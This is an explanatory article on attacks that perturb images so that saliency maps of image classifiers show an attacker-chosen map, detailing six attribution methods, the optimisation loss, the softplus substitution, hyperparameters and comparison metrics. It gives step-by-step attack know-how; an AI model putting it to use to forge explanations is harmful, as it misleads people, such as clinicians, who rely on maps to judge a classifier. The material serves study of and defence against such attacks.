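# Attacks that make a saliency map show what the attacker chooses

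## Saliency maps and what it means to dictate one

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that counted most towards a classifier's decision. People use these maps to check whether the classifier relied on a sensible part of the image. Since 2017, researchers have shown that an attacker can choose what the map shows by changing the image so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. The attacker can make it match the map of a different image, highlight an irrelevant object, or even display a line of text, while barely changing the classifier's output.

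### The classifier and its map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each category on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in much of this research. A final step, the softmax, converts these numbers, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the prediction. A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, scores each pixel by how much it counted towards the classifier's output. For colour images, most methods produce a score per colour channel, and researchers then merge these into one value per pixel.

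This output is usually the logit of the predicted class rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained this choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for a related technique, generating images that score highly for a class. They noted that a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. They also used logits for their saliency maps, and this was the convention by the time of *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues.

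Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed a saliency map for one retinal photograph, using a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes. The high scores fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. Scores were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers inferred that the network relies on a lesion's boundary. They expected that retina specialists might use such maps to build trust in the network's predictions and to decide the grade in borderline cases. A specialist who sees high scores on the lesions has some reason to accept the grade, while one who sees them on an empty part of the retina has a reason to look again. An attacker who chooses the map can therefore influence whether the specialist trusts the grade.

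Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, described a case with higher stakes, in which a doctor uses the saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. Researchers foresaw both uses but did not observe either in a clinic.

### Six ways to compute a map

Researchers have not agreed on a single way to score a pixel. The main experiments on this subject, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), attacked six methods, and a high score means something different in each. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the logit of the predicted class, $h(x)$ is the map, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

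A toy example from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, helps distinguish the methods. Each image has two pixels. The first is the sum of $y$, the quantity the model should recover, and a nuisance value $\epsilon$, which they call the distractor. The second is $\epsilon$ alone. So the image is $(y+\epsilon,\ \epsilon)$, and a linear model recovers $y$ by subtraction: $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. For example, if $y = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the image is $(2.5,\ 2)$ and the output is 0.5.

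The simplest map is the **gradient**, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to deep image classifiers:

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient. A large score, positive or negative, means that a tiny change to that pixel would move the logit a lot. The score measures the logit's sensitivity to the pixel, which can differ from the pixel's contribution. In the toy example the gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the second pixel scores as strongly as the first even though it does not depend on $y$. The model uses it only to cancel the distractor.

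The gradient can also be zero for a pixel that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-pixel function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the activation function $\max(0, z)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though raising the pixel from 0 to 2 changed the output.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's own value:

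$$h(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)$$

For a linear model with no constant term, each score is exactly the amount that the pixel adds to the output. In the toy example the scores are 2.5 and −2, which sum to the output, 0.5. This generally doesn't hold for deep networks, and on the flat function above the score is still zero. The distractor also stays in the map. Raising $\epsilon$ from 2 to 3 changes the scores to 3.5 and −3 but leaves the output unchanged.

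**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced and used on the retina, deals with the flat regions. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$h(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

Each pixel's score is its share of the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, and the scores sum to that difference. On the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the score at $x = 2$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change. The method takes more computing time than a single gradient because, in practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and each point needs its own gradient.

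**Guided backpropagation** comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues. It runs the same backward pass as the gradient but treats the ReLU units differently. Write $z_i$ for the value that entered unit $i$ when the network processed the image, and $r_i$ for the signal that arrives at the unit on the way back. The signal that continues towards the pixels is

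$$r_i' = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } z_i > 0 \text{ and } r_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ordinary gradient applies only the condition on $z_i$. The extra condition removes negative signals, which come from neurons that lower the output. A positive score therefore means that the pixel is connected to the output by at least one path on which every unit was active and every step pushed the output up. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains this interpretation in detail. The result is no longer the gradient of any output, and it tends to look much cleaner than the gradient. For a linear model with no ReLU units, however, the two are identical, so guided backpropagation also returns $(1, -1)$ on the toy example.

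**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, works from an accounting idea and not from a derivative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the output as a quantity of "relevance" to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels, with the total the same at every layer. That requirement leaves open how each neuron should divide its relevance among its inputs. The version that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked uses the z-plus rule, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*:

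$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.6 has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 5 and weights 1, 4 and −1. The positive contributions are 2 and 4, so the first input receives 0.2, the second 0.4, and the third nothing.

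The rule assumes that activations are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but need not hold for pixels, whose values lie between some lowest value $l_i$ and some highest value $h_i$. The layer next to the pixels therefore uses a variant, the z-B rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \big[(x_{i'} - l_{i'})\, w_{i'j}^+ + (x_{i'} - h_{i'})\, w_{i'j}^-\big]}\, R_j$$

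where $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. The numerator measures how much more the pixel does for neuron $j$ than it would at the least helpful value open to it, so it is never negative. Dombrowski and colleagues start with relevance 1 at the predicted class and 0 at every other class, which makes each pixel's score a fraction of one whole. These maps cannot show evidence against the prediction. Other LRP rules can: the heatmaps of tissue samples in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* mark pixels that favour a class in red and pixels that contradict it in blue.

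**PatternAttribution** is the answer that Kindermans and colleagues gave to their own toy example. It keeps the backward pass but replaces each neuron's weights $w$ with $w \odot a_+$, where $a_+$ is a "pattern" learned from data, the direction in which the neuron's inputs actually vary along with its output:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x\,y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x\,y] - w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

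In this formula, $x$ and $y$ are the neuron's inputs and its output before the ReLU, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training images, and $\mathbb{E}_+$ is an average over only the images for which the output is positive. Each pixel's score is its contribution to the output after the distractor is removed. In the toy example, the inputs vary with $y$ only along the first pixel, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$ and the map is $(0.5,\ 0)$. This is the correct map, which the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation all fail to produce.

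The two-pixel example is far simpler than a real classifier, so Kindermans and colleagues also tested the idea on VGG-16, a standard image network. They measured how much of the information about a neuron's output each method's assumed signal direction captures. In the higher layers, the neuron's own weights captured little more than random directions did, while the learned patterns captured far more. This suggests that the distractor problem also occurs in deep networks, though the test covered single neurons, not finished maps.

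The six maps therefore measure different things even when they look alike. A pixel may be bright because the logit is sensitive to it, because it accounts for part of the difference from a black image, or because it received a share of the relevance. A person who glances at a heatmap probably reads all of these as "the classifier relied on this part", and attackers exploit that loose reading.

### The attacker's three conditions

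Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, the small change added to the original image $x$, so that $x + \delta$ is the attacked image. Let $h^t$ be the target map, the one the attacker wants the attacked image to produce, and let $g$ be the network's whole output, with a value for every class. Dombrowski and colleagues count an attack as a success if it meets three conditions:

1. The output stays approximately constant: $g(x + \delta) \approx g(x)$.
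2. The map is close to the target: $h(x + \delta) \approx h^t$.
3. The perturbation is small enough to be hard to see: $\|\delta\| \ll 1$.

Keeping the output constant matters because a different decision could justify a different map. The condition here is fairly strict because it covers the output value for every class. Ghorbani and colleagues had required only that the predicted label stay the same, so confidence could in principle drop, and an alert user might notice.

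The condition on the perturbation uses a norm, a measure of the size of $\delta$, as a proxy for whether people can see the change. Dombrowski and colleagues apply the condition to the perturbation as a whole, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues cap the change to any single pixel value.

An attack dictates a saliency map when it brings the map close to a target the attacker chose. This standard is hard to meet. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a target map fixes about 50,000 scores at once. The target can be unrelated to the image, such as the map of another photograph or a drawing. A region target is much easier to meet because it fixes only where importance should be concentrated and leaves the individual values free.

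As Ghorbani and colleagues are careful to point out, a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the attacked one. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivities differ between the images, even though the images look the same to a person. Recomputing the map from the attacked image is no protection, because it produces the attacker's picture again. The error is in the reader's inference from the bright pixels to the visible things in them.

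### Neighbouring attacks, and where this one came from

An untargeted attack succeeds once the saliency map differs enough from the original, regardless of which pixels end up marked as important. For example, the attack might reduce the importance of the pixels that originally had the most.

Other attacks alter the model instead of the image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image networks so that their maps mislead across a whole validation set, while lowering accuracy by about two percentage points or less. Anders and colleagues proved that, if real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, then for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data and almost any maps the attacker chooses. Both attacks require control over the model that people will use. An attacker who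 dictates a map through the image leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an audit of the model would not reveal the attack.

The first attack to dictate a map by altering the image targeted a region of the map. Ghorbani and colleagues released their paper in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. Most of it is about scrambling maps, but one of their attacks raises the total importance inside an area that the attacker picks. In their best-known example, the attack moves the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still correctly classifies the photograph as a trailer truck. They showed this for the gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP.

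In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues targeted whole maps rather than regions. They adjusted the image step by step to reduce a loss that combines the distance from the target map with the change in the network's output. In one demonstration, a slightly altered photograph of a dog produces the map of a photograph of a cat under each of the six methods. In another, the target is an image of a sentence, and the map of the attacked photograph displays the words "this explanation was manipulated".

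## How an image is optimised to produce a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues find the perturbation with the same method used to train neural networks, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. A computer calculates a loss, a single number that is low when the result is good, and works out how the loss depends on each pixel. It then changes the pixels slightly to reduce the loss and repeats the process many times.

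### The loss

The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the attacked image's map and the target map, summed over all pixels. The second is the squared change in the network's output, summed over all classes. The attacker chooses the second term's positive weight, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too small, the search can reach the target map by changing the network's output, and if it is too large, the output barely changes but the map doesn't reach the target.

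The output term affects how the result can be interpreted. When an attack preserves only the predicted label, as the one by Ghorbani and colleagues did, the rest of the output often shifts considerably. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that nobody can then tell whether the map is wrong. The perturbation may have become relevant to the classifier, and the map may be reflecting that.

An attack succeeds only if the perturbation is hard to see. The loss has no term for the perturbation's size, but the perturbation stays small because the search starts at the original image and takes short steps.

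### The procedure

The attacker needs the network's weights, an image to alter and a target map. In the main experiments, the target is the map of a second, randomly chosen ImageNet photograph.

1. Make a copy of the network with the same weights but with softplus, a smooth function, in place of every ReLU.
2. Run the current image through the copy to get its output and its map.
3. Calculate the loss and its derivative with respect to every pixel value.
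4. Move each pixel value against its derivative, by the derivative times a small number $\eta$, the learning rate.
5. Clamp the image: set any pixel value that has left the valid range to the nearest valid value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Run the finished image through the original ReLU network, and compare its map with the target and its output with the original output.

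Step 3 takes more computation than the corresponding step in ordinary training. A gradient map is itself computed by a backward pass through the network, so the computer has to differentiate through that pass as well. Because the algorithm has to differentiate the map, it works only on maps that are differentiable functions of the image, as a conference reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues pointed out.

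Another reviewer asked why the clamping happens at every step. A likely reason is that the map is very sensitive to the pixels. If the search clamped only at the end, the clamp would remove part of a finely tuned perturbation, and the map could drift away from the target with no steps left to repair it. Clamping after every step lets later steps correct for whatever was removed.

Step 7 is necessary because the victim will look at a map from the original network. An image that produces the chosen map in the attacker's softplus copy might not produce it in the original.

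### Why plain ReLU networks stall the search

The copy is needed because gradient descent on the original network usually has nothing to follow. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. Let unit $j$ receive $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and let the logit be

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$$

The slope of ReLU is 1 when $z_j$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient map is therefore the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the units that are switched on:

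$$h(x) = \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} v_j\, w_j$$

The pixel values affect this sum only through which units are on. A tiny change to the image almost always leaves the same units on, so the map does not change. The derivative of the map with respect to the pixels is therefore zero, and so is the derivative of the first term of the loss, however far the map is from the target.

The gradient map is a first derivative of the network, so its own derivative is a second derivative. ReLU is made of two straight lines, each with a second derivative of zero. Deeper ReLU networks have the same problem because they divide the space of images into regions, each with its own linear function, and the gradient map is constant inside each region.

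The map changes only at the boundaries where a unit switches on or off and the function has a kink. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and thin spike at zero with an area of one. These spikes contain all the information about how to change the map, but gradient descent evaluates derivatives at single points, which almost never land on a spike.

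ReLU's zero second derivative affects some of the other maps differently. For gradient times input, the product rule leaves one nonzero term in the derivative. That term shows how to change a pixel's score by brightening or darkening the pixel with the gradient held fixed, but not how to change the gradient. The LRP rules do not depend explicitly on ReLU's second derivative.

### What softplus changes

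Softplus rounds off the kink:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A unit therefore no longer switches on all at once, and the gradient map of the one-layer network becomes

$$h(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(\beta z_j)\, w_j$$

With softplus, each unit's contribution changes gradually, so a small change to the image makes a small change to the map. The second derivative of softplus is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, a bump centred on zero with height $\beta/4$ and area one, which narrows as $\beta$ grows. The second derivative of ReLU is a spike at zero, and softplus spreads it out so that gradient descent also gets a signal from units whose input is some distance from zero. The signal is strongest from the units closest to switching, which are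 also the ones that a small perturbation can switch.

The attacker replaces ReLU with softplus in a copy of the network, without retraining anything. With a large $\beta$, softplus is so close to ReLU that the copy's output and maps closely resemble those of the original.

### A two-pixel attack

For example, a model might take a two-pixel image and output the value of the brighter pixel, $g(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For the image $(0.50,\ 0.49)$, the first pixel is brighter, so the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. The attacker wants the map to be $(0, 1)$, which would mark the second pixel as the only one that affects the output.

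The model contains a hidden ReLU, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing it with softplus gives the copy

$$g_\beta(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$$

The slope of the softplus is $s = \sigma(\beta(x_1 - x_2))$, and the copy's gradient map is $(s,\ 1-s)$. The map's squared distance from the target is $s^2 + (1 - s - 1)^2 = 2s^2$. The derivative of this squared distance is $4\beta s^2(1-s)$ with respect to the first pixel and the negative of that with respect to the second.

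With $\beta = 10$ and a difference of 0.01 between the pixels, $s = \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$. The derivative is then about $(5.24,\ -5.24)$. The output term adds nothing on this first step, whatever the value of $\gamma$, because the output has not moved yet and the square of the change is at its minimum. A step with learning rate 0.002 moves each pixel by about 0.0105:

$$(0.50,\ 0.49) \;\rightarrow\; (0.4895,\ 0.5005)$$

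After one step, the second pixel is the brighter one. On the original model, the map is exactly $(0, 1)$, and the output has moved from 0.5 to 0.5005.

On the copy, however, the attack seems to have barely started. The map has only moved from $(0.525,\ 0.475)$ to $(0.473,\ 0.527)$, and the squared distance from the target has fallen from 0.55 to 0.45. The copy can also match a target that the original model cannot. If the target were $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the copy would match it exactly at any image with two equal pixels, but the original model would only ever show $(1, 0)$ on one side of that line and $(0, 1)$ on the other.

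Without softplus, the same step does not change the image. The original model's map is $(1, 0)$ at every image where the first pixel is brighter, so its squared distance from the target is 2 at all of them. The derivative of the loss at $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ is $(0, 0)$, so the image stays there however many steps are taken. Starting from a slightly different image would not help, because the output term would then have a derivative but would only move the output back towards its original value.

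A linear model, such as $f(x) = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, has the same gradient map, $(0.7,\ 0.3)$, for every image. No search can find an image with a different map, and there is no ReLU to smooth. Gradient times input does vary with the image, but each pixel's score is proportional to its value. To double a pixel's score, the attacker has to double its value, which a viewer would probably notice.

### Raising beta during the run

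The two-pixel model also shows a trade-off in choosing $\beta$. A low $\beta$ keeps the derivative large enough to guide the search over a wider range of brightness differences. If the first pixel is brighter by 0.1 rather than 0.01, the derivative is about 5.7 with $\beta = 10$ but only 0.018 with $\beta = 100$, roughly 300 times smaller. With $\beta = 100$, the search would start very slowly.

A low $\beta$ also makes the copy less faithful. The largest gap between softplus and ReLU is $\ln 2/\beta$, which is 0.069 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. Because of this gap, the search can keep changing the image after the attack has worked. The scores on the copy come within 0.01 of the target only once the second pixel is brighter than the first by 0.46 with $\beta = 10$, a large change for values between 0 and 1, or by 0.046 with $\beta = 100$.

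Dombrowski and colleagues therefore start low and finish high. At step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, they use

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T}$$

with $\beta_0 = 10$ and $\beta_e = 100$. The growth is by a constant factor, so over 1,500 steps $\beta$ rises by about 0.15% per step and passes 32 at the halfway point. They report slightly better results with this schedule than without it and say that it is not essential. They don't use it for LRP, where it brought no speed-up. That fits with the absence of an explicit second derivative in the LRP rules.

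DenseNet-121, an image classifier with many more layers than VGG-16, needed a different range of $\beta$, from 30 to 300, because at lower values the copy's map did not resemble the original network's map. The right values therefore depend on the network, and an attacker can check them beforehand by comparing the two maps on an unaltered image.

### Settings used in the experiments

These are the settings for the main experiments on VGG-16, which Dombrowski and colleagues list in the supplement to their paper.

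| Map | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| Gradient times input | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 500 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| LRP | 1,500 | 0.0002 |
| PatternAttribution | 1,500 | 0.002 |

Integrated gradients has the fewest steps and the largest learning rate. Each of its maps took 30 gradients in these runs, so each step takes far more computation than with the plain gradient. That may be why it is run for fewer steps, although the supplement gives no reason.

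For the gradient map, Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked three other image classifiers. They used 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 for ResNet-18, 2,000 at 0.0005 for DenseNet-121, and 4,000 at 0.001 for AlexNet. The main text gives the number of steps as a few thousand in the preprint and a few hundred in the published version, while the supplement's figures for VGG-16 lie between the two.

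The supplement also lists two weighting factors, $10^{11}$ and $10^6$, for all six methods. The first multiplies the mean squared error of the map. It is so large because each map sums to one over 50,176 pixels, which makes the average score about 0.00002 and its square about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. For CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the first factor is only $10^7$.

It is less clear what the second factor multiplies. According to the supplement, it weights the mean squared error of the images, but the loss in the main text has no such term, and its second term concerns the network's output. This matters for reproducing the attack because, if the supplement were right, the search would directly penalise visible changes to the image and would not constrain the network's output.

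The main text is almost certainly right. For their runs on several architectures, Dombrowski and colleagues say they minimise the main text's loss but hold the logits constant, instead of the output after the softmax as in the main experiments. In those runs, the second factor for VGG-16 and the gradient map drops from $10^6$ to 10. A drop makes sense if the factor applies to the output, because logits vary over a much wider range than probabilities, so a change in them needs less magnification. If the factor applied to the image, there would be no obvious reason to reduce it by a factor of 100,000, since the image, the network and the type of map are all the same.

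On that reading, the factors also give a $\gamma$ of about 0.0005 for 50,176 pixels and 1,000 classes. This differs from the ratio of the factors because they multiply averages, whereas the loss uses sums.

### Why many pixels help

With two pixels and one output to hold constant, the attacker can move only along a path. In the example, that path runs straight up from $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ to $(0.50,\ 0.50)$, then turns left. The output is exactly 0.5 throughout, but the map changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ at the corner.

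A colour image for VGG-16 has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ pixel values. Holding one logit constant removes one direction in which the attacker can change the image. Even if the attacker holds all 1,000 logits constant, at least 149,528 independent directions remain in which a small enough step changes no output. The gradient map depends only on the predicted class, so Dombrowski and colleagues hold only that class's output constant in their theory, which leaves 150,527 directions.

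None of these movements changes the gradient map while the image stays inside one linear region, so the attacker has to cross kinks. Having many pixels makes this easier too, because the input to a unit deep in the network sums contributions from a large part of the image. Suppose such a unit depends on 10,000 pixel values, each with an effective weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 0.001 in the helpful direction, the unit's input shifts by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. That could easily switch the unit on or off, though each change is only about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

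The surface of equal output in a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is perpendicular to each piece, so its direction changes only at the kinks. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues worked through an example with two inputs and two ReLU units. Along its line of equal output, the gradient is $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ on the first piece, $(1.41,\ 0)$ on the second and $(0.71,\ -0.71)$ on the third. An image classifier has millions of units, so a short path along the surface can cross many kinks and turn the gradient a long way while the output stays the same. The same geometry also limits how far the map can turn, and one family of defences is based on that limit.

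### Not every target is within reach

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the target map as arbitrary. Their experiments support this for the kinds of target they tried, but no theorem guarantees it. The two-pixel model is a counterexample, because its gradient map can only be $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units has at most $2^m$ different gradient maps, because each unit is either on or off. This number is enormous for a realistic $m$ but still finite, so most targets can at best be approximated.

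Some maps can be reached only by changing the image visibly. From the image $(0.90,\ 0.10)$, the attacker can reach the map $(0, 1)$ only by making the second pixel brighter than the first. Keeping the output at 0.9 then means raising the second pixel by 0.8, which anyone would see. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for fully connected ReLU networks in 2020. If the output stays constant along the path from the original image to the attacked one, the squared change in the gradient map is at most the number of kinks on the path times a constant that depends on the weights. An image's map therefore can't change much if there are few kinks nearby. The bound doesn't show which target maps within it are reachable.

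The target map fixes 50,176 scores and the required output fixes 1,000 more numbers, while the attacker controls 150,528 pixel values. Having so many spare unknowns suggests that a solution may exist, as it usually would if the equations were linear. It doesn't guarantee one, because the equations are nonlinear and the solution must also lie very close to the original image.

The evidence that an attacker can produce a wide range of maps therefore comes from experiments. For each method, Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 randomly selected images, using the map of another photograph as the target. These targets are probably fairly easy to reach, because each is already known to be the map of at least one image. The map that displays a written sentence is stronger evidence, because no ordinary photograph would produce it, but it is only one example.

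The targets were also easier to match than a full gradient. Before comparing a map with its target, the researchers summed the absolute values of the three colour channels at each pixel and scaled the map to sum to one. The attack therefore had to match only how the importance was distributed over the image, not the overall strength of the gradient, its split between the colours, or whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit.

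## Measuring whether the chosen map was reached

Whether an attack has produced the chosen saliency map depends on how close the attacked image's map is to the target map. Many papers instead report how far the map has moved from the original map, a different quantity that is much easier to make large.

### Ways to compare two maps

Dombrowski and colleagues compared maps using mean squared error, Pearson correlation and structural similarity. Other researchers often count how many of the most important pixels two maps share. In the formulas below, $a$ and $b$ are two maps with $N$ pixels each.

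The mean squared error averages the squared difference between the two scores at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$$

It is zero only when the maps are identical. Its size depends on the scale of the scores, so the reader can't interpret the number without knowing that scale.

The Pearson correlation shows whether the scores in the two maps rise and fall together:

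$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 when two maps differ only in overall brightness or contrast, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Cosine similarity, one of the measures in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), uses the same formula without subtracting each map's average. For maps without negative scores, it can therefore be high even when the map shows none of the target's pattern. For example, a completely flat map has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a target whose standard deviation equals its average.

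The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, give this formula:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $c_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values, prevent division by very small numbers. SSIM is high when brightness, contrast and pattern all agree locally. It is 1 for identical pictures and can fall to −1. The choice of $L$ matters for saliency maps. If a map sums to one over 50,000 pixels and $L$ is 1, the constants are far larger than the terms computed from the scores, and almost any two maps get an SSIM close to 1.

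Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. It suits heatmaps because people mostly look at the bright parts, but it doesn't measure the order of pixels within the top $k$ or any differences outside it. Some papers report intersection over union instead, which gives a lower number for the same partial overlap. If two sets of 1,000 pixels share 500, the top-k overlap is 0.5 but the intersection over union is 500/1,500, or about 0.33.

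The measures can give conflicting results even on a strip of six pixels. Suppose the target map is $(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The table compares three other maps with this target, using the whole strip as a single SSIM window with $L = 1$.

| Map | Squared error | Pearson | SSIM | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1/6 at every pixel | 0.056 | undefined | 0.02 | undefined |
| Shifted: (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
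| Uneven: (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.053 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1 |

The flat map has a lower squared error from the target than the shifted map does, although the flat map highlights nothing and a viewer might not notice a shift of one pixel. The uneven map has a perfect top-2 overlap with the target even though it puts nearly all the importance on one pixel.

### What an error of a billionth means

When a map's scores sum to one over 224 by 224 pixels, the square of the average score is only about $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$, so even a poor match has a tiny squared error. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) reports errors of roughly $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ on ImageNet, which are about the size of the squared average.

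A flat map is a useful baseline, and its squared error equals the variance of the target. If the target's standard deviation equals its average, the flat map's error is $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$, so an attack that ends at $10^{-9}$ has 2.5 times the error of the flat map. But if the target spreads its importance evenly over a tenth of the pixels and is zero elsewhere, the flat map's error is $3.6 \times 10^{-9}$, and the same attack has less than a third of that error.

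The map of an unrelated image is another natural comparison. For two maps with the same total and the same standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

An uncorrelated map has an error of $2\sigma^2$, twice that of the flat map. An attacked map with the target's spread has a lower squared error than the flat map only if its correlation with the target is above 0.5.

The error also depends on image size. A CIFAR image has only 1,024 pixels, so the average score is about $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ and its square about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. An equally good match therefore has an error about 2,400 times larger than on a 224-by-224 map. The weighting factors for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 roughly cancel this difference. Multiplied by these factors, the squared average scores are 40 for ImageNet and 9.5 for CIFAR-10.

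Even with the right comparison, squared error may not reflect how similar two maps look to people. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues noticed that a smaller distance from the target did not always make an attack more "convincing", and they called for a better measure.

### Reaching the target and leaving the original

Random noise alone can lower top-k overlap without making a saliency map look very different. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel value at random by 8 levels out of 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps barely changed because the noise rearranged importance within small areas.

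They also measured how far the map's centre of mass moved, and found that this distance matched their impression of the change better than top-k overlap or rank correlation did. This distance can't establish that a map reached its target, because two very different maps can have the same centre.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) proposes a new attribution method and tests it with the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The attack pulls the first photograph's map towards the second's, but the reported SSIM and Pearson correlation compare the attacked map only with the original. These scores are a reasonable measure of how much of the original map survives, though a low score could mean either that the attack reached its target or that it merely scrambled the map.

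Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, try to move importance to a chosen part of the image, but their main measure is also the overlap between the original and attacked maps. In their comparison, ordinary attacks that aim only to change the label produced even lower overlaps. The comparison is uneven because those attacks could change each pixel value 32 times as much, but it still shows that low overlap with the original map isn't evidence that importance moved to the chosen part.

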